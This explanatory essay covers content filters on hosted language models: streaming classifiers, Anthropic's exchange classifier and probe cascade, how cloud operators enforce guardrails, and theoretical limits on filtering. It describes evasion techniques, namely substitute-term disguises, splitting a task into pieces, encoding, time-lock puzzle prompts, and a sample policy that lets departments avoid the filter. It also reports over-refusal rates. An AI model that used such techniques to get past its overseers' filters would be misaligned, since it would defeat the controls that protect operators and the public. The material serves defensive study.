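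- Checking each chunk while the model writes the next adds 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens a second, because ten tokens then take the model at least 62.5 milliseconds. At 320 tokens a second the filter falls slightly behind, and the total rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

The last arrangement releases each chunk only after it passes the filter, so the user reads no unchecked text and still sees the answer appear gradually. The figures are from a simulation, and delays in a busy service would probably be less regular.

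Amazon's cloud service lets customers choose between two modes for filtering streamed responses. By default, the filter scans each chunk before the user receives it, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026). In the faster mode, the service sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background, so a user may read forbidden text before the filter cuts off the rest. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives the default interval between checks as 50 characters. A longer interval means fewer checks but larger chunks.

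How much exposure matters depends on why the deployer wants the filter. A deployer worried only about cost might accept the faster mode, because the first three lines of a Python program are of little use to the person who asked for it, and stopping early saves most of the cost of writing the program. But one sentence of treatment advice could be enough to create liability, so a deployer in regulated work would do better to hold each chunk until the filter has passed it.

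Streaming also makes a filter somewhat less accurate, because it has to classify unfinished text. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two guards built by Alibaba's Qwen team, one that classifies complete responses and another that classifies every token. On English responses, the largest full-response version has an average F1 of 83.9 out of 100, against 81.1 for the largest streaming version. The streaming guard flags a response only if it classifies two successive tokens as unsafe or controversial, which reduces false alarms. In almost 86% of 813 test responses, its first flag was in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the first problematic one.

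A filter that checks an answer repeatedly has more chances to stop it wrongly. If each of 16 checks has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the filter could cut off as many as 1.6% of good answers. Filters designed for complete text can raise false alarms much more often when they check partial answers. On a test set that Yu and colleagues built, the largest full-response Qwen guard had an F1 of 95 on finished answers. When it checked them sentence by sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe answers at some point.

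SentGuard, which was trained on partial answers, wrongly flagged an average of 7.4% of safe answers across five test sets. One of these sets came from the same source as its training data, which gave it an advantage there. Cutting off 7% of good answers would make a customer-service bot close to useless, but such a bot would presumably write far fewer borderline answers than these safety benchmarks contain.

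### Anthropic's first filters

The best-documented filters in production are Anthropic's, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first generation. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with buying restricted chemicals. A language model generates example prompts and responses from the list, which are used to train one classifier to check prompts and another to check responses.

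At every token, the output classifier gives a new score that estimates whether the complete response will be harmful, and the system stops the stream if the score passes a threshold. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) also treats streaming moderation as forecasting. The alternative is to wait until the text already written is harmful, which is closer to what the Qwen guard learns to do.

In one test, which used a sample of prompts from people paid to break the system, about 14% of attacks succeeded against the model's safety training alone and 2% succeeded once an input classifier was added. Adding the output classifier as well reduced this to 0.5%. But this prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat site, far too much for real use. An improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the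 model.

A software error in the prototype's blocking step released up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged a response. As a result, one tester seemed to have beaten the prototype completely.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix two weaknesses that later testing found in checking prompts and responses separately. A user can scatter fragments of a forbidden request through harmless material, so that the request becomes recognisable only when the model assembles it. The model can also answer in substitute terms that only the prompt explains, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. Disguises of this general kind also made the model perform worse. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%.

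### The exchange classifier

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt alone. As the model writes, it checks each new batch of tokens together with the prompt and the answer so far. The system can store its earlier computations, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every batch.

The researchers took the kind of classifier they already used for prompts, a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 3.5, and gave it the response as well, without training it specially for this. This used about 50% more compute than the old pair of prompt and output classifiers, because the old output classifier was a smaller model.

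To compare the systems, Anthropic offered rewards to outside testers (red-teamers) for getting detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old pair, and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and, by the testers' own reports, took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

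### What a cascade costs

Running a capable classifier on every exchange wastes computation, because almost all exchanges are harmless. A cascade runs a classifier that needs little computation on everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more capable one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images. The first stage can raise many false alarms, because a false alarm there leads to more computation, not a refusal.

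Let *c₁* be the cost of running the first stage on an exchange, *c₂* the cost of the second stage, and *e* the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. The average cost per exchange is

*C* = *c₁* + *e* × *c₂*

In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. Taking *c₂* as 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, so the cascade uses less than half as much compute as running the second stage on all traffic. The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77%, which matches their figure.

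They report a larger saving, a factor of 5.4, because they compare the cascade with the older exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient second-stage classifier accounted for a factor of three by itself. Multiplying that by the cascade's saving gives almost seven, so the rounded figures don't match exactly, but much of the improvement came from a better-engineered classifier rather than from the cascade.

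By the same formula, the cascade's compute figure would still be 0.33 even if the first stage escalated nothing, so further large savings require a first stage that uses less compute. The need for accuracy limits how far that compute can be cut, because the second stage never receives what the first stage misses, and the cascade's recall therefore can't exceed the first stage's.

### The probe and the combined score

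The cheapest first stage that Cunningham and colleagues found is a probe, which reuses activations that the model has to compute anyway. At each token *t*, it calculates

*z_t* = *W*ᵀ*ψ_t* + *b*

Here *ψ_t* is a long list of activations from all the model's layers, and *W* and *b* are learned numbers. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts *z* into a probability that the exchange is harmful. This probe updates its score throughout the answer, whereas the one in the scoping study by Yunis and colleagues gave a single result after the prompt.

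Two changes to the training made the probe much better. The first averages *z* over 16 successive tokens, so that a single odd token cannot trigger a flag. The second changes how errors are weighted, because the labels apply to whole exchanges and do not mark where the harm begins. If two exchanges open with the same harmless sentences and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 for the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token in proportion to e^*z̄*, where *z̄* is the averaged score. Tokens that look harmless then count for very little, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm counts heavily, which is appropriate when one flag can end the answer.

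For an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe needs an estimated 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. In a test on some 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the cascade's first-stage classifier and nearly as well as the second, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

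In the final system the probe monitors every exchange and escalates some of them to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system doesn't then discard the probe's score. It combines the two scores as log-odds, *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

*z*_final = 0.55 × *z*_probe + 0.45 × *z*_classifier

Suppose the probe gives a probability of 0.9 and the classifier 0.2. Their log-odds are 2.20 and −1.39, and the weighted sum is about 0.58, which corresponds to a probability of 0.64. The classifier's low score has brought the combined probability well below the probe's 0.9, but whether the system refuses depends on the threshold.

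Combining scores helps most when the classifiers make different mistakes. The probe's scores agreed less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and the probe and external classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for these comparisons on the same data they used to report the results, which makes the combinations look somewhat better than they are. Equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the small classifier, so the bias is probably slight.

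The probe uses almost no compute and escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the formula gives a *C* of about 0.055, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. This eightfold reduction matches the reported saving.

### What the figures are measured against

Cunningham and colleagues compare all four systems directly:

| System | Compute, relative to the old pair | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of production queries refused |
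|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the compute the old filters used. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system uses roughly 1% as much compute as the model itself for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The often-quoted fortyfold saving compares the final system with the exchange classifier, which used the most compute of the four.

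The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, a trial on live traffic alongside the normal service, which covered Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues define the rate as the share of all queries that the system would refuse, while Anthropic calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries. If harmful queries are rare, the difference is small, and the rate on harmless queries can hardly be higher than 0.05% because that figure includes every wrongful refusal.

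Anthropic also describes the rate as an 87% drop, but that compares it with the 0.38% from 2025, which was an increase in refusals measured on a small sample of conversations. Compared with the 0.073% for the old pair in the table, the rate fell by about a third. The final system refused slightly more queries than the two before it.

Red-teaming of the final system took an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that got the system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but weak evidence that it is harder to break than the earlier cascade, on which testers found five vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and each attempt had the same small chance of success, testers would find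 one vulnerability or none in 198,000 attempts about half the time. Even at the old pair's rate, the chance would be around 12%. The questions and rewards also changed between campaigns. Experts outside the reward programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find attacks on the earlier cascade that worked across all the questions, so the failure of paid volunteers to find such an attack on the final system doesn't prove that none exists. The cost savings are much better established than the differences in security.

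### From a weapons filter to a task filter

All these results are for a filter that blocks a narrow class of dangerous content. Most conversations have little to do with such content, so a very low refusal rate is achievable. A task filter has to reject nearly everything outside a small permitted set, and some of its hardest cases closely resemble permitted requests, as in Li and colleagues' tests on banking questions. The 0.05% refusal rate is therefore very weak evidence of what a task filter could achieve.

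The exchange classifier is probably the easiest part to reuse because nothing in its design depends on harm. A version that was also given the bot's system prompt and the earlier messages could be used to work out what "And what about my son?" refers to. Anthropic's prompt classifier worked on whole exchanges without special training. Chua and colleagues' filter might not, since it was trained only on pairs of system prompts and user prompts, which included no responses.

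The cascade's cost formula applies to any filter, but *e* could be very different. If the scoping study's probe were the first stage, it would escalate the 19% of permitted prompts that it wrongly rejected in one experiment, instead of refusing them. For the bot with 10,000 messages, that means about 1,970 escalations, including the off-task messages it caught, so checking them would cost about a fifth as much as running the second stage on everything. In the reversed experiment, where the probe wrongly rejected 4% of permitted prompts, it would escalate about 5% of messages, close to Anthropic's figure. A probe that makes too many errors to refuse customers' messages by itself may still be accurate enough to choose which ones the second stage checks. It would still let through the 7% to 9% of unfamiliar off-task requests that it missed in those experiments, unless the deployer lowered its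 threshold and paid for more escalations.

Cunningham and colleagues did not test any of these parts for task restriction, which would also need a different measure of security. Someone planning a weapon needs reliable answers to many questions, so it makes sense to count attacks that work on most of a fixed list of questions. But someone who wants free code from a restaurant's chatbot needs only one working program, so the share of off-task requests that get a useful answer would be a more useful measure for a task filter.

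A company that rents a model over a network normally receives only text. It can run its own exchange classifier on that text, but only the model's operator can add the probe and the combined score.

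## How a cloud operator enforces the filter

The operator of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can run every request through its checks, including checks the customer would rather avoid.

The cloud operator and the model's developer may be different companies. Amazon, for example, runs Anthropic's models on Bedrock, its cloud service for language models. An insurer that builds a bot on Bedrock can set rules for the bot's users, but it must also follow Amazon's and Anthropic's rules.

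### The path of one request

Suppose the imaginary insurer's bot runs on such a service, and someone asks it for a Python program that sorts a list of names.

1. The insurer's server forwards the message with a secret key that identifies its account. The operator checks that the account is active and may use this model.
2. The input filter checks the message. If it rejects the message, the model never runs.
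3. If the message passes, the model starts to write an answer.
4. The output filter checks the answer, either in pieces or when it is complete.
5. The operator releases the text that has passed. If a filter in Google's service blocks an answer, it empties the field that would have held the text, and the service returns a code for the reason, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*.
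6. The operator logs the request. Its terms determine whether it keeps the text and for how long.

The insurer can rewrite its website and system prompt and delete any filter on its own server, but it can't skip the operator's checks, because the only route to the model goes through the operator's software.

A company can also use the account check to make its own staff keep a filter on. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) introduced a permission rule that specifies a required guardrail, Amazon's term for a set of filters. Bedrock rejects any request with a different guardrail, so an employee who builds a new bot under that rule can't substitute a weaker filter.

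### Who may loosen the filter or switch it off

Amazon offers something close to a task filter. According to AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, a customer can list up to 30 forbidden topics, each with a definition of up to 200 characters and up to five sample phrases. But AWS tells customers not to define a topic by exception, such as "All contents except medical information". The insurer therefore can't forbid everything except questions about its policy, but it could forbid medical advice, investment advice and programming, and rely on the system prompt for the rest. That might work fairly well with a strong model, since the best ones in Lei and colleagues' tests already refused nearly all plainly unrelated questions.

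The insurer's administrators can change this guardrail at any time, but a large company can prevent its departments from doing so. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) describes a feature that lets central administrators impose one guardrail on every account in an organisation. The preview documentation, AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), states that departments can't modify the imposed version and that the strictest setting takes effect when several guardrails apply.

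Administrators can still set this up badly. They have to create the guardrail separately in each region. Departments can also mark which part of a prompt the filter should check, and AWS advises administrators to have the filter ignore these marks so that nobody can use them to avoid it. The sample policy in the same instructions doesn't ignore the marks, so copying it unchanged would let people avoid the filter this way.

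Microsoft keeps more control over its customers. Its filters rate violent, hateful, sexual and self-harm content by severity and block medium and high severity by default. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, any customer may loosen the filters to block only high severity, but switching them off requires Microsoft's approval. In December 2025 only "managed customers" could apply for approval, and Microsoft was not accepting new ones.

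Within those limits, a customer's developers can override a deployment's setting for a single request, according to Microsoft. Microsoft also explains in its overview that an agent's guardrail fully replaces the guardrail on the model it uses, even if the agent's is weaker. To set a firm minimum for all its model deployments, a company can have an administrator use what Microsoft calls guardrail policies.

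Google's filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information are always on. Customers can configure the filters for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content, and these are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models.

Google also sells a screening service called Model Armor, in which an organisation can set minimum requirements, called floor settings. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* describes these as a way to prevent developers from compromising security standards. But if settings conflict, the more local one applies, and an administrator with the right role can replace or disable the inherited settings for a single project. Amazon's rule is therefore safer for an organisation that doesn't trust its departments to keep the central settings.

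| Filter | Who may loosen it | Who may switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, a department's own guardrail | The department's administrators | The same |
| Amazon, guardrail imposed on all accounts | Central administrators only | The same |
| Microsoft, four harm categories | Any customer, down to high severity only | Customers approved by Microsoft |
| Google, four harm categories | Any customer | Any customer (off by default) |
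| Google, child abuse material and personal data | Nobody outside Google | Nobody outside Google |
| Google, Model Armor floor settings | Administrators, including those of a single project | The same |

Microsoft's and Google's harm categories would not stop the request for a sorting program. An insurer using either service would need to add its own task filter, which it could remove at any time.

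### What hosting adds to the classifier

When an operator replaces a hosted filter's classifier with a better one, later requests go through it without any effort from the customer. Operators don't always make such updates. Google ties its configurable filters to the model version and does not update them for versions it has already released. This keeps the filters' behaviour predictable, but a weakness may remain until the customer moves to a newer model.

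The operator can also compare requests over time, which makes even a poor classifier useful. Suppose a filter catches only 30% of off-task requests and wrongly flags 1% of permitted ones. Someone who connects a coding tool to the insurer's bot and sends 200 off-task requests in a day will collect about 60 flags, while an insurance broker who sends 200 legitimate questions will collect about two. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the broker has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of reaching even ten. They may not be independent, since a broker who writes in an unusual style could trigger the same mistake repeatedly, so a person should probably look at the messages before anyone closes the account.

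Microsoft describes an abuse monitoring system of this kind that scores patterns in a customer's traffic, including how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether repeated attempts to break the safeguards suggest intent. An automated review follows, usually by another language model, and Microsoft employees may read the messages if its confidence is too low. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* that companies which build applications on language models also need such logs, both to detect misuse and to investigate it afterwards. The insurer can find the person with the coding tool more easily than Microsoft can, because the cloud operator normally sees all the bot's users as a single account.

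An operator that confirms abuse can cut the customer off. Microsoft emails the customer first and usually allows time to explain or fix the problem, but it may suspend or end access if the abuse is severe or continues. AWS may suspend customers who break its terms or don't answer its questions. The insurer could lose its bot because of a few users, so it has a reason to police them itself.

Operators can also make exceptions for particular customers. AWS advises public-sector customers to check the model provider's rules on uses such as surveillance and facial recognition before they build anything. The provider may grant exceptions to some of these restrictions but not to others. An operator can lift a filter for one vetted account and restore it later without changing the filter for anyone else.

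### Applying the policy and recognising the behaviour

A hosted filter can fail because the service applies the operator's policy incorrectly, or because the policy doesn't detect the behaviour the operator wants to stop. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two problems, and its framework, LMSM, addresses the first. LMSM's design is borrowed from the part of the Linux operating system that checks each access to a file or other object before allowing it.

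Applying a policy correctly is harder than it sounds when the filter is a probe. To save time, a server generates answers for many users in one batch, and a request's place in the batch can change as others finish. The server could attach one user's score to another user's answer. Some speed optimisations can also prevent the probe from running, and careless software might treat a missing score as a pass. LMSM therefore has three requirements:

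- Each score stays with the request that produced it.
- The service runs every check that the policy calls for and records whether it ran.
- No text goes out until the checks that cover it have finished. If a check fails to run, the user gets a refusal.

Zhang and colleagues tested more than 37,000 requests and found no score attached to the wrong request. They also disabled the probe's input in 416 cases, and the service refused every time. When they removed the mechanisms that keep scores with their requests, the classifier was just as good, but ordinary batching led the service to release 878 responses to harmful prompts that it otherwise refused under the same policy.

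How well the policy recognises harm is measured separately. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, HarmBench attacks succeeded 39.4% of the time without the policy and 3.3% with it, while wrongful refusals on 250 safe prompts rose from 0.8% to 3.1%. Better serving software would not stop the remaining attacks, because LMSM had already applied the policy as written. One of the policies checks an answer only once, after 64 tokens, so the service can apply it perfectly and still release forbidden text that appears later.

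Anthropic's first prototype failed to apply its policy when a software error released text that the classifier had flagged. The red-teaming results for Constitutional Classifiers++ are mostly evidence of how well the classifiers recognise prohibited content. A deployer testing a hosted task filter should look for failures of both enforcement and recognition, for example by sending many requests at once as well as unusual ones.

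LMSM is a research system that does not yet support splitting a model across several chips, which limits its use with large models. Its threat model covers attacks by users and assumes that the operator has installed the filter honestly. That assumption is reasonable for a cloud service, but it does not cover an operator who wants to remove the filter.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

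OpenAI has relied on hosting to justify selling its models to the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In February 2026 the department was in a dispute with Anthropic over how it could use Claude. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. But Anthropic would not accept the department's new terms, which in its view made "virtually no progress" on preventing mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, Fortune (2026) reported.

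The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. Anthropic objected that the proposed contract included legal language that would let the department disregard the safeguards at will. A second report by Fortune (2026) suggested that the dispute could depend on how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance".

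OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: OpenAI's models may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. OpenAI says it can enforce these because the models run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" that it operates and whose classifiers it can update. It also says that security-cleared OpenAI staff will be involved and that it will not put models on edge devices (hardware in the field, such as a drone's onboard computer).

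OpenAI needs these technical measures because its published contract language prohibits less than its red lines do. The contract allows "all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. On 2 March OpenAI announced an added clause against intentional domestic surveillance, including through commercially acquired personal data. It also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. OpenAI says later changes in law or policy can't loosen the terms. Readers can't confirm this for every rule, because the published text gives an issue date for the weapons directive but much of the rest refers only to "applicable" law.

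Keeping the model in the cloud prevents the department from running it aboard a weapon that has lost its network connection. OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would require edge deployment, so its arrangement rules them out. This is less convincing, because a weapon with a working connection could receive instructions from a model in a data centre, and people could use the model's answers to program a weapon in advance. OpenAI would then depend on its classifiers and staff to notice such uses.

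Surveillance may be even harder for a classifier to recognise. A request to match names across two lists could be for payroll or for tracking political opponents, and the text might be much the same. The new clause prohibits *intentional* surveillance, but the filter can check only what the department sends. Records of many requests should help, if OpenAI's cleared staff can read them.

Outsiders can't check most of this. OpenAI has released only excerpts of the contract, and the models run in classified environments. The company has not published the classifiers' recall or false positive rate for these uses, or explained what happens if the department objects to a refusal. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract after a violation, but it would have to detect the violation first. The public also can't verify OpenAI's claim that the agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's, because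 neither contract is available in full.

An operator that controls the filter can still come under pressure to change it. After the talks failed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a step that OpenAI opposed. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Other companies may consider these consequences when deciding whether to refuse a government's terms.

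### Privacy, location and dependence

A filter can check text without keeping it. Microsoft says it stores no prompts or answers for content filtering. But looking for patterns across requests requires some record, and the simplest is the text itself.

Amazon's rules for storing traffic on Bedrock differ by model. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that Amazon keeps all traffic for up to 30 days and that its staff may read what the classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models, Amazon keeps only the flagged traffic. Amazon does not pass the stored text to the developers. Eligible customers can have Amazon store nothing from the two Claude models until the end of December 2026, after which the 30-day rule applies to those customers too.

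Customers who buy directly from OpenAI face similar terms. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. A customer needs approval to keep its text out of these logs, and OpenAI may withdraw that option for particular models and customers after written notice. Approved customers also become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies.

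This privacy weakens the monitoring. Microsoft lets some customers with sensitive data opt out of storage and human review, but warns that it may then detect abuse less accurately. According to a post on Microsoft Tech Community, any remaining automated checks happen in memory, and the system then discards the text. OpenAI now offers a compromise in which automated monitoring continues while the customer controls the storage. Amazon plans something similar, but both arrangements require more technical work from the customer.

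Some organisations also have to control where their data goes. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions, but for seven of them, including Britain and Canada, it does not promise to run the model in the same region. A British hospital could therefore have its text stored in Britain and processed abroad. Where regional storage or processing is available, OpenAI charges 10% more for eligible models released since 5 March 2026.

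Amazon's topic filter checks code-related content only in its Standard tier, which requires the customer to let Amazon route text to other regions for checking. An insurer that wants to block programming requests would have to accept that routing or use a system prompt, which is a cheaper safeguard.

Customers also depend on the operator to keep their services running. AWS warns that a wrong or malformed guardrail identifier in an organisation-wide policy will make every Bedrock request from the affected accounts fail. This is safe because no request goes through unfiltered, but it would take all the company's bots offline at once. Microsoft estimates that each checkpoint adds a delay of 50 to 100 milliseconds even when nothing goes wrong. An agent that uses one tool can pass through four checkpoints, one for the user's message, one for the answer and two for the tool, which would add 200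 to 400 milliseconds.

A hospital that can't accept these terms may run a model on its own servers. Patients' notes then stay in the building and no cloud provider can suspend the service, but the hospital also controls the point where the filter is enforced.

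## Errors and evasion while the filter is running

Filters also fail when nobody has tampered with them, either because they misclassify a message written in good faith or because a user deliberately evades them.

### What filters misjudge

Filters make many mistakes because real messages differ from their training data. If the imaginary insurer starts selling travel cover, a filter trained on health insurance may refuse questions about lost luggage. A filter can also let forbidden requests through when the text is unfamiliar. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 notes, for example, that a user and a model can converse in a language that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand.

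Other requests are on the border of the permitted scope. A customer might ask the insurer's bot for a letter appealing against a rejected claim, which concerns the policy but is also a writing task and perhaps legal advice. Two of the insurer's employees could disagree about whether to allow it, so the filter's measured error rate depends partly on who labelled the test requests. The institute suggests that misuse with few legitimate applications may be easier to block without harming useful work, an advantage that task filters mostly lack.

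A user may also present forbidden work as permitted work. A statistics exercise about insurance premiums can look much like a customer's question about premiums. Lei and colleagues used exam questions disguised in this way.

Finally, a user can divide a job into parts that each look permitted. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) models this as a series of small requests, mixed with harmless and unrelated ones, which a user can spread over many messages, tools and outside agents. An agent working through such a series typically does some damage, such as obtaining someone's login details, several steps before it completes the job. A monitor that waits until the whole plan is clear may therefore act too late.

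A filter that judges one message at a time will miss a forbidden task if every part of it looks permitted, even if the filter refuses by default.

### The argument that no filter can judge every meaning

Better training data should reduce all these errors, but Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM Censorship* that it can't eliminate them. They treat a filter as a function that returns a text unchanged if it belongs to the permitted set *P*, and otherwise replaces it with a permitted text such as a refusal. A syntactic rule defines *P* by the form of the text, such as by banning certain words, while a semantic rule defines it by what the text means or does.

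Their argument about semantic rules begins with computer programs:

1. A semantic rule judges a program by its behaviour.
2. Language models can write programs, and can receive them as input.
3. By Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.
4. No filter can therefore judge every program correctly.

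To illustrate the third step, suppose a program runs a long calculation and deletes a file only if the calculation ends. To predict whether the program will delete the file, the filter has to determine whether the calculation ends, and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and write answers of limited length. They point to the long struggle to detect malware as evidence that the practical problem is hard anyway. They also offer an argument that works for answers of limited length, with three premises:

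- If a text is forbidden, an encoded version is equally forbidden for a reader who can decode it.
- The model can apply any reversible transformation that the user describes.
- The filter doesn't know which transformations the user can reverse.

Any permitted text could be a transformed version of a forbidden one, so a filter that must rule this out has to block every text or none.

This result proves less than it seems to, because it treats any output that could hide forbidden content as if it did. "Your plan covers physiotherapy" could encode something forbidden, but only if the user had arranged the code with the model, and the conversation would normally contain that arrangement. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover filters that use both the prompt and the response, such as exchange classifiers. Their analysis also leaves out probes.

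### Forbidden wholes from permitted parts

The argument about divided work applies to syntactic rules too. Suppose a forbidden text *w* = *S*(*e₁*, …, *eₙ*) consists of permitted pieces *e₁*, …, *eₙ* arranged in a structure *S*. If a user who knows *S* requests each piece in a separate conversation, they can assemble *w* themselves, and it never passes through the filter.

A forbidden text can always be split into permitted pieces, because every text consists of letters and a model that can't produce letters is useless. But a user who assembles a text from single letters must already know what it says. Splitting helps only a user who knows how the pieces fit together but lacks the information in them. It works even less well against a bot limited to a narrow task, because a fragment of a Python program is as off-task as the whole program.

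In the most extreme version, the filter permits only two answers, and the user recovers a forbidden text one bit at a time. A program of 2,000 characters, at eight bits per character, would take 16,000 conversations, and the model would have to compute the same program in each. This is a valid objection to a claim of perfect security, but it is not a practical way to get free code from a restaurant's chatbot.

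Glukhov and colleagues conclude that filtering is a security problem and that better machine learning alone won't solve it. A better classifier makes fewer mistakes on typical messages, but an adversary searches for the mistakes that remain. Security engineers expect some attacks to succeed and try to limit the damage, for example by monitoring users and restricting what untrusted users can access. The insurer's bot can't reveal other customers' records if it has no access to them, even when the filter fails.

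A filter could also allow only prompts and answers that someone has approved in advance. This would turn the model into a large lookup table and destroy most of its value as a general assistant, though the design might suit a bot that only gives opening hours.

### When a perfect filter is possible

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce every finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can determine for every text whether the policy forbids it. A perfect filter would itself be such an algorithm, so the "only if" half is nearly immediate. If the policy is undecidable, any filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

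The theorem's "infinitely many" counts texts without considering how often they occur. For any pattern of use, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks as small a share of the traffic as one likes. It passes the permitted texts on a long but finite list and blocks everything else. Nobody could compile that list for a real chatbot, but its existence means that the theorem sets no minimum error rate for ordinary traffic. Amer and colleagues show that a perfect filter always exists if answers have a maximum length, although no general method can construct it for an undecidable policy.

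Task restriction often avoids the undecidable part of the problem. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect method for separating harmful programs from harmless ones, but the insurer's bot shouldn't write programs of either kind. Its filter only has to recognise that a text is a program, which is much easier than predicting what the program does. The filter for a coding assistant that is allowed to write only harmless programs still has to separate the two.

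"Questions about our health policy" does not specify a precise set of texts, so the theorem can't be applied to it until someone defines that set. Amer and colleagues stress that the definition determines whether exact enforcement is possible. Exact enforcement can still be possible for rules about actions instead of text. For example, if a bot can issue refunds, software that checks each action before it happens can block every refund without interpreting the conversation, provided no action bypasses the software.

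### Filters with less computing power than the model

Most filters use far less computing power than the models they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that this gap can make an input filter fail. They revised the work as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). Their main theorem needs several assumptions:

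- The filter runs much faster than the model and can't see its weights, although the filter's builders may have queried the model during training.
- Innocent users send a wide variety of prompts.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but take a long series of steps to solve, even for someone with many computers.
- The model solves a puzzle hidden in a prompt and follows the instruction inside.

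The proof uses a well-known puzzle whose solution is the remainder when *r*^(2^*t*) is divided by *n*, the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but as far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to start with *r* and square *t* times in succession. The attacker chooses *t* so that the model has time to solve the puzzle and the filter doesn't. Ball and colleagues then show that such a puzzle can replace the random choices made in writing an ordinary prompt. The resulting prompts look innocent to any filter that is much faster than the model.

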